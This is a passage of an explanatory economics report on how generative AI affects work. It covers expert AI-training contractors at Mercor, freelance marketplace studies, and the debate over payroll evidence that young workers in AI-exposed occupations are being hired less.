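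According to El Chmouri, the AI is meant to replace entry-level tasks at investment banks. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that the company works with experts to improve and evaluate its models in different fields, and that outside suppliers recruit and pay them. The strict formatting rules suggest that OpenAI wanted output a bank could use without an analyst redoing it. But automating these tasks wouldn't necessarily eliminate the analysts' jobs. Analysts typically work more than 80 hours a week on live deals, so a bank could use the time saved to shorten their hours, take on more deals or hire fewer of them. Hiring fewer would also leave the bank with fewer people to train as senior bankers, which is the problem that Garicano and Rayo model.

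### A new kind of job

Mercor describes AI developers and businesses as racing to "automate every task in the economy", with human expertise as the bottleneck. But it also argues that this race creates work. Foody says millions of people will spend the next decade teaching machines judgement and taste, while leaving routine tasks to agents and moving on to more valuable work.

Foody is predicting what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks for people make up for those they lose to machines. There is some evidence that this kind of work is growing. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that data annotator, a job preparing material for training AI, ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing US jobs. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

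The amount of new work is still small. In November 2026, Foody wrote that more than five million experts in Mercor's network were "getting paid" to train AI. According to Mercor's website, the company pays experts a total of $4 million a day, which would average 80 cents each across five million people. Most of them must therefore have signed up but have little or no paid work. According to Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, more than 30,000 contractors are active in a given week.

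At Mercor's claimed average of about $95 an hour, $4 million a day pays for about 295,000 hours of work a week, which is just under ten hours each for 30,000 people, or about 7,400 full-time jobs. The finance chiefs whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed expected AI to eliminate a net 500,000 US jobs in 2026. Ten companies the size of Mercor would provide work equivalent to only about 15% of those jobs, and not all of it would be in the US.

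It is harder to judge whether the work will last. Foody argues that professionals need to know both how to do a task in general and how their company does it, and that no model starts with this knowledge. The US has more than 800 occupations, companies have their own systems and standards, and tax law changes every year, so experts could have new material to teach for a long time. But a model that learns new procedures as quickly as a new employee does would need far fewer scoring guides. The linguist's experience also suggests that some fields can run out of profitable questions quite early.

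Tacit knowledge is one of the main advantages experienced professionals have over AI, and this work could also weaken that advantage, because a scoring guide is an attempt to write the knowledge down. An experienced lawyer who explains why one clause matters more than another is turning some of that knowledge into training data.

### What the experts earn

Pay varies widely with expertise. In October 2026, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights lawyers, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS, which cites Bloomberg. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) reported Mercor listings in January 2026 from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts. Mercor's general *Expert Model Trainer* listing offers $50 to $140.

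Mercor's figures for average hourly pay don't show a clear rise. Foody said in September 2025 that the company paid an average of $95 an hour, compared with about $30 at Scale AI and Surge AI, according to Business Insider. Mercor's website gave the average as $86 in January 2026 and later as more than $95. Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor's clients pay, so a client would pay roughly $136 to $158 for an hour that earns an expert $95.

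An hourly rate is also a poor guide to yearly income, because projects can stop without warning. Longreads excerpted an essay by Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter who turned to AI training when television work became scarce. Between February and April 2026, four platforms hired and dismissed Fowler on seven projects. Mercor responded that it gives workers as much notice as possible. Projects stop suddenly partly because developers order a batch of data, pause to see whether it improves the model, and then change or cancel the order. The platform passes this uncertainty on to its contractors, who have no guaranteed hours.

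### Training a replacement

Many workers object to what they are helping to build. Angelo, citing a Wall Street Journal interview, reports that Katie Williams, who used to work in news and social-media marketing and now describes and rates videos for Mercor, joked to friends about "training AI to take my job someday". Dzieza interviewed an illustrator in her fifties who had already lost 85% of her commissions in a year, which she blamed on generative AI. She then found that most of the openings matching her skills were for training it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the workers as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and artists, employees with a second job, and new graduates who can't find a first one.

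Workers can't protect themselves by refusing the work individually. If one illustrator turns it down and another accepts, the first loses the fee and the model still learns to illustrate. Daron Acemoglu told Dzieza that workers may need organisations like unions to own and sell their data collectively, because companies could otherwise get them to undercut one another until the price collapses. Confidentiality agreements make organising difficult, since workers often can't say which AI developer they worked for or even describe the project to one another.

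Mercor's treatment of less specialised workers gives some support to Acemoglu's worry. According to Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, Mercor told thousands of contractors in November 2025 that a project called Musen was ending because its scope had changed, then offered them a project called Nova at $16 an hour instead of $21, a 24% cut. Workers told Dzieza that the job, tagging videos, hadn't changed. The new rate was below California's minimum wage, then $16.50, but minimum wages don't apply to independent contractors. One worker told Business Insider that they had wanted to boycott Nova but couldn't afford to.

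Scale AI had cut a team of generalist contractors a month earlier, and Elon Musk's xAI dismissed about 500 generalist trainers that September while promising to recruit more specialists. AI training has therefore begun to displace some of its own workers, starting with those whose tasks need the least expertise. Generalist work still exists, though. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) quotes a late-November email inviting the science writer John Horgan to write prompts and grade answers for Mercor as a "Generalist Expert".

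Several lawsuits dispute whether these workers are contractors. California entitles employees, but not contractors, to a minimum wage, overtime pay and rest breaks. Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that it had misclassified workers in the state, according to the law firm King & Siegel (*Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*). A proposed class action in Texas, reported in May, accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 people (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). A month later, Mercor asked the judge to send the case to private arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). If courts decide that the workers are employees, training data will cost more and the jobs will become more secure, although platforms could recruit more people in countries with weaker protections.

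At least seven other class actions followed a data breach at Mercor, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. The plaintiffs also allege that Mercor used recorded job interviews to train AI models. If that is true, some applicants helped train AI without being hired. Mercor lost Meta as a client because of the breach, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, but investors doubled their valuation of the company to $20 billion by November.

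### Why freelance marketplaces react first

On marketplaces such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com, professionals sell ordinary clients short jobs, such as a blog post, a logo or a week of programming. If AI can do the next job, the client doesn't order it and owes no notice or severance pay. The marketplaces record which jobs clients post, what they offer to pay and whom they hire, so researchers can compare the weeks before and after the release of a new AI model.

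Most of these researchers use difference-in-differences to separate the effect of AI from other changes. Suppose writers' average monthly earnings fall from $1,000 to $970 after ChatGPT's release, while those of freelancers whose work AI can't do rise from $1,000 to $1,020. The estimated effect on writers is −$30 − $20 = −$50, or 5% of their earlier earnings. This assumes that without ChatGPT, both groups' average earnings would have changed by the same amount.

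Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou used this method on Upwork data in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024). After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, freelancers in the writing occupations most exposed to it, such as proofreading and copy-editing, got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than other freelancers. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, released earlier that year, had a similar effect on designers and illustrators, who got 3.7% fewer jobs and earned 9.4% less. Earnings fell by more than the number of jobs, so freelancers also earned less per job.

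In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied demand for freelance work using nearly 1.4 million job posts from a large marketplace between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared types of work that AI could do with types that depend more on manual effort, such as audio and video services. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, weekly posts for work exposed to it had fallen by 21% relative to the manual group. Posts for work exposed to image generators fell by 17%.

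| Type of work | Change in job posts relative to manual-intensive work |
|---|---|
| Writing | −30% |
| Software, app and web development | −21% |
| Graphic design | −18% |
| 3D modelling | −16% |
| Engineering | −10% |

The remaining jobs in the fields exposed to ChatGPT were slightly more complex and paid slightly more. Autor and Thompson's model predicts this pattern when automation removes the easier part of an occupation's work.

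Ole Teutloff and colleagues (2025) used finer categories in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorting more than three million job posts into 116 groups of skills and classifying each group as substitutable by ChatGPT, complementary to it or unaffected. By September 2023, demand for substitutable skills such as writing and translation was 20–50% below what earlier trends implied, with the sharpest falls in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for complementary skills varied. It rose by 24% for machine-learning programming and nearly tripled for building AI chatbots, but clients seeking complementary skills wanted fewer beginners.

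### Reconciling 2% with 50%

These estimates range from a 2% fall to a 50% fall partly because they measure different things. Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed people already working on the platform, who have reviews and regular clients. When clients post fewer jobs, newcomers may bear most of the loss. Many posts also never lead to a hire, so posts can fall by more than paid work does.

The results also depend on how jobs are categorised. Demirci and colleagues found a large fall in software work as a whole, while Teutloff and colleagues found strong growth in parts of it. Both can be right if clients stopped paying for simple websites and started paying for chatbots. A programmer who could switch from one to the other might not have lost anything.

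All three comparisons are imperfect. Writers who lose work may start bidding for jobs in the comparison group, which lowers earnings there and hides part of AI's effect. Technology companies were also cutting back in late 2022 as interest rates rose and the pandemic boom ended, which probably reduced demand for programmers more than for audio editors. That would exaggerate AI's effect on software work. The cutbacks are a less convincing explanation for the larger falls in writing and translation, where ChatGPT was already most useful.

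It is also unclear whether experience protects freelancers. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found no sign that a good record protected them, and some evidence that the best freelancers lost most. AI may have made average writers good enough that clients stopped paying extra for excellent ones. But in the fields Teutloff and colleagues studied where AI complements human work, beginners did worst. A good record probably helps more when AI can't yet deliver the finished product.

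AI can hurt good freelancers even if clients buy as much work as before. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). Before ChatGPT, clients were willing to pay more for freelancers who wrote proposals tailored to the job, because the effort was a sign of ability. Once anyone could generate such a proposal in seconds, clients stopped valuing it. In the paper's simulation of a market where written applications carry no information, clients hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

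### Evidence from company spending

The studies of job posts end in 2023, when models were far weaker than they are now. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), by Ryan Stevens of the American expense-management company Ramp, extends the evidence to the third quarter of 2025. Stevens used Ramp's payment records to measure what businesses spent on marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr and what they paid AI developers. Businesses that had relied most on freelancers before ChatGPT adopted AI earlier and more heavily than others, and cut their freelance spending more.

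The businesses that relied most on freelancers spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar less they spent on freelancers. That figure leaves out the time of the businesses' own employees, who may have done the work with AI's help, and the businesses may also have dropped some of the work. It therefore doesn't show that AI did a dollar's worth of freelance work for three cents, but it does suggest that cost was not much of an obstacle to replacing freelancers.

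AI agents still fail most of the Upwork projects in the Remote Labor Index, which are long and often visual. This is consistent with large falls in demand for freelancers, because demand fell most for short pieces of text. A client can also use AI for most of a project and finish it without a freelancer.

### What Upwork and Fiverr say

Fiverr's founder and chief executive, Micha Kaufman, told employees in an April 2025 email that "AI is coming for your jobs" and for his own as well, and advised them to master AI tools in their fields. That September, Fiverr announced that it would dismiss about 250 people, or 30% of its staff, to become what Kaufman called an AI-first company. Earlier in the year it had launched Fiverr Go, which lets freelancers train an AI model on their own work and charge clients for what it produces. These freelancers keep earning from the AI's output, unlike contractors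 who train models for OpenAI.

Upwork presents AI as a source of work for freelancers. In November 2025, its researchers tested AI agents on more than 300 simple jobs from the marketplace, chosen because agents had a reasonable chance of completing them. The researchers reported that feedback from human experts raised completion rates by up to 70%. Upwork earns a share of what clients pay freelancers, so it has a reason to emphasise that agents need people.

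The companies' financial results for the third quarter of 2025 were mixed. Upwork's revenue grew 4% from a year earlier, to a record $201.7 million, and spending on AI-related work grew 53%. But the total value of freelancers' work on the platform grew only about 2%, and the number of active clients fell by about 7%, to 794,000. Revenue can grow faster than freelancers' earnings because the company charges fees and sells advertising to freelancers.

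Fiverr's revenue grew about 8%, mostly from services other than its marketplace. It had about 12% fewer active buyers than a year before, but they spent about 12% more each on average, so total spending fell by about 1% (0.88 × 1.12 ≈ 0.99). If AI had taken over many small jobs, as Teutloff and colleagues found, one would expect fewer clients with larger budgets. But both companies had also been pursuing larger clients, and small businesses may have had less to spend. The totals also don't show whether translators who lost work got any of the new AI-related jobs.

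### From freelancers to employees

Freelance jobs are unusually easy to hand to AI. The client has already separated the task from the rest of the business, written instructions for it and decided what a good result looks like. AI does best under these conditions in tests such as GDPval. Salaried professionals also spend part of their time working out what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility for the result.

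Employees' jobs also disappear more slowly than freelance work. Suppose AI takes over a fifth of a company's writing. The company can cut its freelance budget by a fifth in the same month. If 10% of its salaried writers leave each year, it needs about two years to reduce their number by a fifth without dismissals. A fall in freelance work on the marketplaces could therefore be an early warning for salaried staff in the same occupation. In Anthropic's interviews, more of the companies had cut outside contracts than employees' positions, which is consistent with freelancers losing work first.

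But employees can benefit when freelancers lose work. A marketing manager who used to order blog posts on Upwork may now produce them with AI, which makes the manager more productive and possibly harder to replace. In that case, marketplace data overstate the fall in demand for the occupation as a whole. Stevens's payment records can't distinguish this from AI replacing people outright, because they don't show what the companies' employees were doing.

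The results also apply much better to some professions than to others. Writers, translators, designers and programmers do similar work whether they are freelance or salaried. Auditors and trial lawyers rarely sell their main services through online marketplaces, and their clients often need a licensed professional to sign the result. Junior employees in these professions have more in common with freelancers than their senior colleagues do, because a senior colleague gives them separate, clearly described tasks and checks their work.

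## Young workers in payroll and hiring records

If AI takes over short, clearly described tasks first, junior employees should be the next group affected after freelancers. Young American graduates are finding it harder to get work. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, puts their unemployment rate at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Economists disagree about how much AI has to do with this, and much of the argument is about one company's payroll records.

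### A shortfall of 19%

ADP runs the payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million people in the US. In the August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. For each month, they have the age, job title and base pay of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They divide occupations into fifths by their Eloundou exposure ratings.

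Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths. It rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers that each group had at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the others had 110. Dividing one by the other gives

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

so young employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. About half of this gap comes from growth in the other occupations, not losses in the exposed ones. Total employment of people this age fell by only 1.9%.

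Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%. A slump that hit everyone in these occupations equally would not produce that difference between age groups.

The 19% shortfall isn't directly comparable with the headline figures in earlier versions of the study, which were 13% and then 16%. Those came from a regression that compares occupations within the same firm, so that the result doesn't just reflect young people in exposed jobs working for struggling employers. The 19% comes from a simpler measure, which already showed a 15% shortfall in July 2025.

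The within-firm results have since become less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their matching of job titles to occupations and filled in many missing titles. Under the first version's sample rules, the regression then gives a decline of about 5% for the most exposed fifth of occupations, which is not distinguishable from zero, and about 12% for the second most exposed fifth.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

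The number of young people in an occupation can fall because more leave or because fewer are hired. In the ADP records, young workers' separation rates have fallen since 2022, and they fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones, so dismissals and resignations can't explain the gap. Hiring rates also fell, and they fell further for young people in exposed occupations.

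Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses data that match employers with their employees. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12.4% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. The main cause was an immediate drop in hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only as a share of a smaller young workforce. These data group people by industry and state, not occupation, so a young receptionist at a software company counts as exposed and a young programmer at a supermarket chain may not.

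Neither source identifies which employers use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, infer this from job advertisements. They count a firm as an adopter once it has advertised for someone to introduce or run generative AI in its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 US firms (less than 4%) had done so. These firms accounted for about 16% of the jobs in the study, which tracks jobs through LinkedIn profiles.

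Between 2015 and 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to the others. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to. Juniors at adopters also left less often than before, but hiring fell by much more. In a separate comparison based on the date of each firm's first such advertisement, junior employment starts to fall about two quarters after that date and is down 8% after two years.

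The definition misses firms whose staff use ChatGPT without a specialist's help. These firms end up in the comparison group, which probably makes the estimated effect too small. A more serious worry is that firms that recruit AI specialists differ from other firms in many ways and may have had other reasons to stop hiring juniors in 2023.

Junior jobs could also be falling because start-ups that need few beginners are replacing older companies that used to train them. In September 2026, the Dallas Fed tested this with job advertisements from Texas firms that existed throughout the period. These established employers were cutting back too. The more exposed ones had cut their postings by 5–6% by mid-2024 and by 8–9% by early 2026, about as much as postings fell across exposed occupations as a whole.

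Employers are also changing the junior jobs they still advertise. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, measured how exposed the tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements were to AI. Average exposure began to fall in 2023. From the third quarter of that year, about 52% of the fall came from employers advertising fewer highly exposed jobs, 39% from employers asking for less exposed tasks in the same kind of job, and the rest from the two changes happening together. For senior jobs, employers mainly advertised fewer of the highly exposed ones, while for junior jobs they made both changes. Hosseini and Lichtinger similarly found that, at firms that adopted AI, exposed tasks became rarer in advertisements for junior jobs but not senior ones.

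### Book learning and experience

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. They found that employment of young workers fell most in occupations where automation use, in which people hand whole tasks to Claude, is common. For each standard deviation of additional automation use, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower for 22- to 25-year-olds and about four points lower for 26- to 30-year-olds, with only a small difference for workers over 30. Complementary use had no clear effect on young workers, but it was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved in the decline, because it is hard to see why higher interest rates or a shortage of good graduates would hurt young workers mainly in occupations with high automation use.

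Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge but complements tacit knowledge. To test this, they had a small OpenAI model score 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 for each kind of knowledge, based on their descriptions. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with high scores for codified knowledge, while employment of older workers grew faster in occupations with high scores for tacit knowledge. Only the result for tacit knowledge holds up after accounting for how many people in an occupation went to college. This isn't surprising, since people acquire most of their codified knowledge in college.

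Pay gives some further support. At the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis, in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, calculated how much more experienced workers earn than beginners in 205 occupations. The median premium is 40%, but it is under 10% for fast-food cooks and ticket agents and over 100% for lawyers and credit analysts. Davis then looked at how wages have grown since 2022:

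| Experience premium in the occupation | Change in wage growth for one standard deviation more AI exposure |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 percentage points |
| Median (40%) | −0.05 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Higher than in 90% of occupations | +0.2 points |

Davis's interpretation uses Autor and Thompson's distinction between expert and inexpert tasks. Looking up case law is a new lawyer's most expert task, but it is routine for a partner. If AI takes it over, the new lawyer loses the work that justified hiring them, and the partner gains time for negotiation. The effects on wages are small, though, and in the ADP data, young workers' base pay has grown at about the same rate in more and less exposed occupations. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in law, finance and technology.

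Software employers also seem to want more experience. According to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), firms that adopted the programming assistant GitHub Copilot hired as many experienced engineers as before but looked for higher qualifications. In experiments, weaker workers often gain the most from AI, so these firms could have lowered their requirements and let AI make up for missing knowledge.

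*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used millions of university syllabuses to measure how much of what students learned was material that language models can handle. After 2022, graduates who had studied more of this material found their first jobs faster, and those who went into highly exposed occupations started on higher pay. We would expect the opposite if AI had made this knowledge worthless. Perhaps people need it to direct an AI model and check its answers. The students who take these courses may also simply be stronger candidates.

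### The hiring slump of 2022

The main rival explanation is that interest rates, not AI, stopped employers from hiring. In March 2022, the Federal Reserve began its fastest series of rate rises in four decades. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, show that advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April, then fell sharply for the rest of the year, although ChatGPT didn't come out until the end of November.

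Iscenko and Curto Millet are economists at Google, which would benefit if people worried less about AI and jobs, but their argument about timing is strong. By June 2023, almost half of the decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had reported for young software engineers and customer-service workers had already happened. OpenAI didn't launch a version of ChatGPT with privacy guarantees for companies until that August, and few large employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot by June.

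Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that a general hiring slump looks like a problem specific to young workers when data are divided by age. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the number aged 22 to 25 falls by 25%, from 400 to 300. The number aged 35 to 40 doesn't change, because the 34-year-olds who turn 35 replace the 40-year-olds who turn 41. They found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel.

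Unemployment records show a similarly early start. Frank and colleagues used monthly claims for unemployment benefit to estimate the risk of unemployment in each group of occupations. The risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. The change closely tracked the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and once the researchers allowed for that, exposure after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. However, people who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment benefit, so these records miss most of the people that employers stopped hiring. Frank and colleagues therefore also looked at LinkedIn profiles, and found that graduates from the class of 2021 onwards were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT's release.

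Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) conceded part of this in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. In their within-firm regression, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they accept that other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. On this account, AI is responsible for less of the decline, but the timing is much less of a problem because far more companies had usable AI tools by 2024.

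Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't accept that interest rates explain the rest. Both sides rely on an earlier study by Zens, Böck and Zörner of how monetary policy affects occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that rate rises hit workers with easily automated tasks harder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its data and found that occupations with high AI exposure tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. The data come from before 2020 and mostly capture effects on industries that make goods, so they may understate how much software start-ups depend on low interest rates.

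Two other tests suggest that interest rates played a limited role. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the 12.4-percentage-point fall in young employment in exposed industries, leaving at least nine points for other causes. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that juniors at AI-adopting firms were more sensitive than other juniors to surprise changes in interest rates.

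Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a drop in hiring takes years to have its full effect on the size of an age group. If an occupation recruits only 22-year-olds and its intake drops permanently from 100 a year to 80, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls from 400 to 380 after one year, 360 after two, 340 after three and 320 after four, and then stops falling. A single drop in hiring in 2022 could therefore widen the gap until 2026. But hiring would have to stay low throughout, even though interest rates have come down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found similar gaps among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where fewer people start work at 22. If the gap is still growing in 2027, a drop in hiring in 2022 will be a poor explanation for it.

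### Graduates and remote work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also checked whether other features of exposed occupations could explain the gap. The estimates from these checks differ slightly from the 19% because they compare only the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth, among firms that had used ADP since 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Standard error |
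|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

The last estimate is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval, about −19 to +3 points, includes both no gap and a gap as large as the original.

Education is clearly the control that matters. One possible reason is that the pandemic disrupted the schooling of recent graduates, and employers became more reluctant to hire them for any job, whether or not it was exposed to AI. In line with this, employment of young workers fell in occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, and the declines differed only modestly by AI exposure. But if AI replaces what people learn at college, controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.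 Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the education control as the two ends of a range. The data can't narrow the range much because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there are no highly educated but unexposed occupations to compare with.

Worse college teaching can't explain a fall in employment among young workers without degrees. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the most exposed lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, and the split extends to workers as old as 30. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025, since updated to mid-2026) found that employment of under-30s fell by about 8% for each standard-deviation rise in an occupation's exposure, and by about 10% among those without a degree.

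The fall they found was in office support and especially customer service, not in the technical occupations where AI had improved most, which complicates the idea that AI mainly threatens highly trained beginners. Part of the fall reflects steady employment of young workers in health care and other personal services, which they used for comparison. The gap in the ADP data also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude all computer occupations, so it isn't mainly due to programmers.

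Remote work could hurt beginners because they are harder to train from a distance, and most jobs exposed to AI can be done from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online professional profiles, found that the link between AI exposure and junior employment largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on ADP records, the link with AI exposure grew stronger and the link with remote work weakened. The two datasets cover different workers and define juniors differently, and it isn't clear which result applies more widely.

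The starting point was also distorted by the pandemic, when young people's employment in exposed occupations boomed. By mid-2020 it was about 13 points higher, relative to unexposed occupations, than in 2018–2019. This relative measure has since fallen by about 30 points. It was back to its 2018–2019 level by about November 2022 and is now about 17 points below it.

### The same pattern after 2001 and 2008

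Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in periods before generative AI existed. They used the same government data as Tucker and compared 22- to 24-year-olds with 35- to 44-year-olds in the 21 states with long enough records. The table shows changes in employment, converted from their logarithmic estimates into percentages.

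| Group | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, most exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, most exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative fall for the exposed young | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The last row is the young workers' exposed-to-other ratio divided by the older workers' ratio. For the latest period, this is (0.87 / 1.09) / (1.02 / 1.07) ≈ 0.84, a fall of 16%.

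Young people in what are now AI-exposed industries therefore fell behind by about the same amount after two ordinary recessions, so a gap of this size can arise without AI. But the US hasn't had a recession since ChatGPT came out. In the earlier periods, older workers in the exposed industries lost jobs too, while this time their employment held steady or grew slightly. Meng and Chen also measured the gap over 30 overlapping three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the worst of the 2008 recession. Nearly all the results were between −8% and +9%, well short of −16%.

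Another of their tests gives weaker support for AI as the cause. They shuffled the exposure scores at random among industries in the same broad sector, so that banking might get the score for insurance. The shuffled scores produced a gap at least as large as the real one about 12% of the time. Much of the pattern may therefore come from sectors such as technology and finance as a whole, rather than from the industries within them where AI can do the most.

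### Outside ADP's clients

The ADP clients in the sample are larger than typical American employers, and their jobs are more exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey that records both age and occupation. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in the ADP data. The gap in the survey was only 2.2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

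The two sources agree more closely on knowledge workers. In professional services, information and finance, the gap was 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey. The sources disagree mainly about education, health care and public administration, where the survey found young employment growing much faster in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. The Census Bureau also changed its population estimates in 2024 to count migrants better, which especially affected the survey's totals in those sectors. The 19% is therefore probably too high for the whole country, but the problem seems real in the industries where most young lawyers, accountants, consultants and programmers work.

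The smaller monthly household survey is noisier. Meng and Chen found almost no relative decline in it up to June 2025, then one of about 12% between July 2025 and September 2026. Even then, the number of young people in exposed occupations had stayed flat, while young employment elsewhere had grown by 8%. If every combination of occupation and state is weighted equally instead of by its size, the 12% decline becomes about 2%, which is not distinguishable from zero.

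### Why the cause is still in dispute

Baird and colleagues (2026), cited by Meng and Chen, found that adoption of GitHub Copilot was associated with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Hosseini and Lichtinger found the opposite for AI adopters in general. Copilot began as an aid to people writing code, so it may complement beginners while more autonomous AI replaces them. Firms that buy Copilot may also have been expanding their software teams anyway. In both studies, employers chose whether to adopt AI, and their reasons for adopting it can also be reasons to hire more or fewer juniors.

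The ADP records can't settle this, because they are anonymous and Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell which firms use AI, so they could only compare states. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment of young workers fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most and fell least in the states that use it least. But heavy use of Claude probably goes with a large technology industry, which had other problems. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* associates about 45% of the fall in the employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds with growing demand for AI jobs. However, it measures that demand by counting job advertisements that list AI skills, and a company that wants a machine-learning engineer isn't necessarily automating anyone's work.

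AI could also reduce hiring before it does any of the work. Hosseini and Lichtinger think the fall in early 2023 came too soon to be caused by automation, and suggest that firms held back from hiring people for jobs they expected AI to take over. This would answer Iscenko and Curto Millet's objection that companies couldn't have reorganised so fast. It would also mean that some of the lost jobs could come back if AI does less than employers expected.

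Even a convincing comparison between firms wouldn't show how many jobs were lost nationally. If a firm that adopts AI hires ten fewer graduates and other firms hire those ten, the comparison shows a large effect even though no graduate is out of work. To identify the cause, researchers would need records of which employers used AI, and for what, before they decided whom to hire or replace. Meng and Chen call for such data, which no large American source yet has.

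Payroll, tax and résumé records show that the youngest workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind, mainly because employers hire fewer of them. AI is a more plausible cause of the gap's widening since 2024 than of the fall in 2022 and 2023, when interest rates were rising, the pandemic boom was ending and few companies had AI that could do a junior's work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is responsible.

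## Employment and pay across the whole workforce

The 19% gap for young workers in exposed jobs would barely show in figures for all ages. If 22- to 25-year-olds make up a tenth of an occupation, losing 19% of them shrinks the occupation by 1.9%. Most studies of the whole workforce find no effect of AI on employment, but an effect that small would be hard to detect in most of them.

### Little difference between exposed and unexposed jobs

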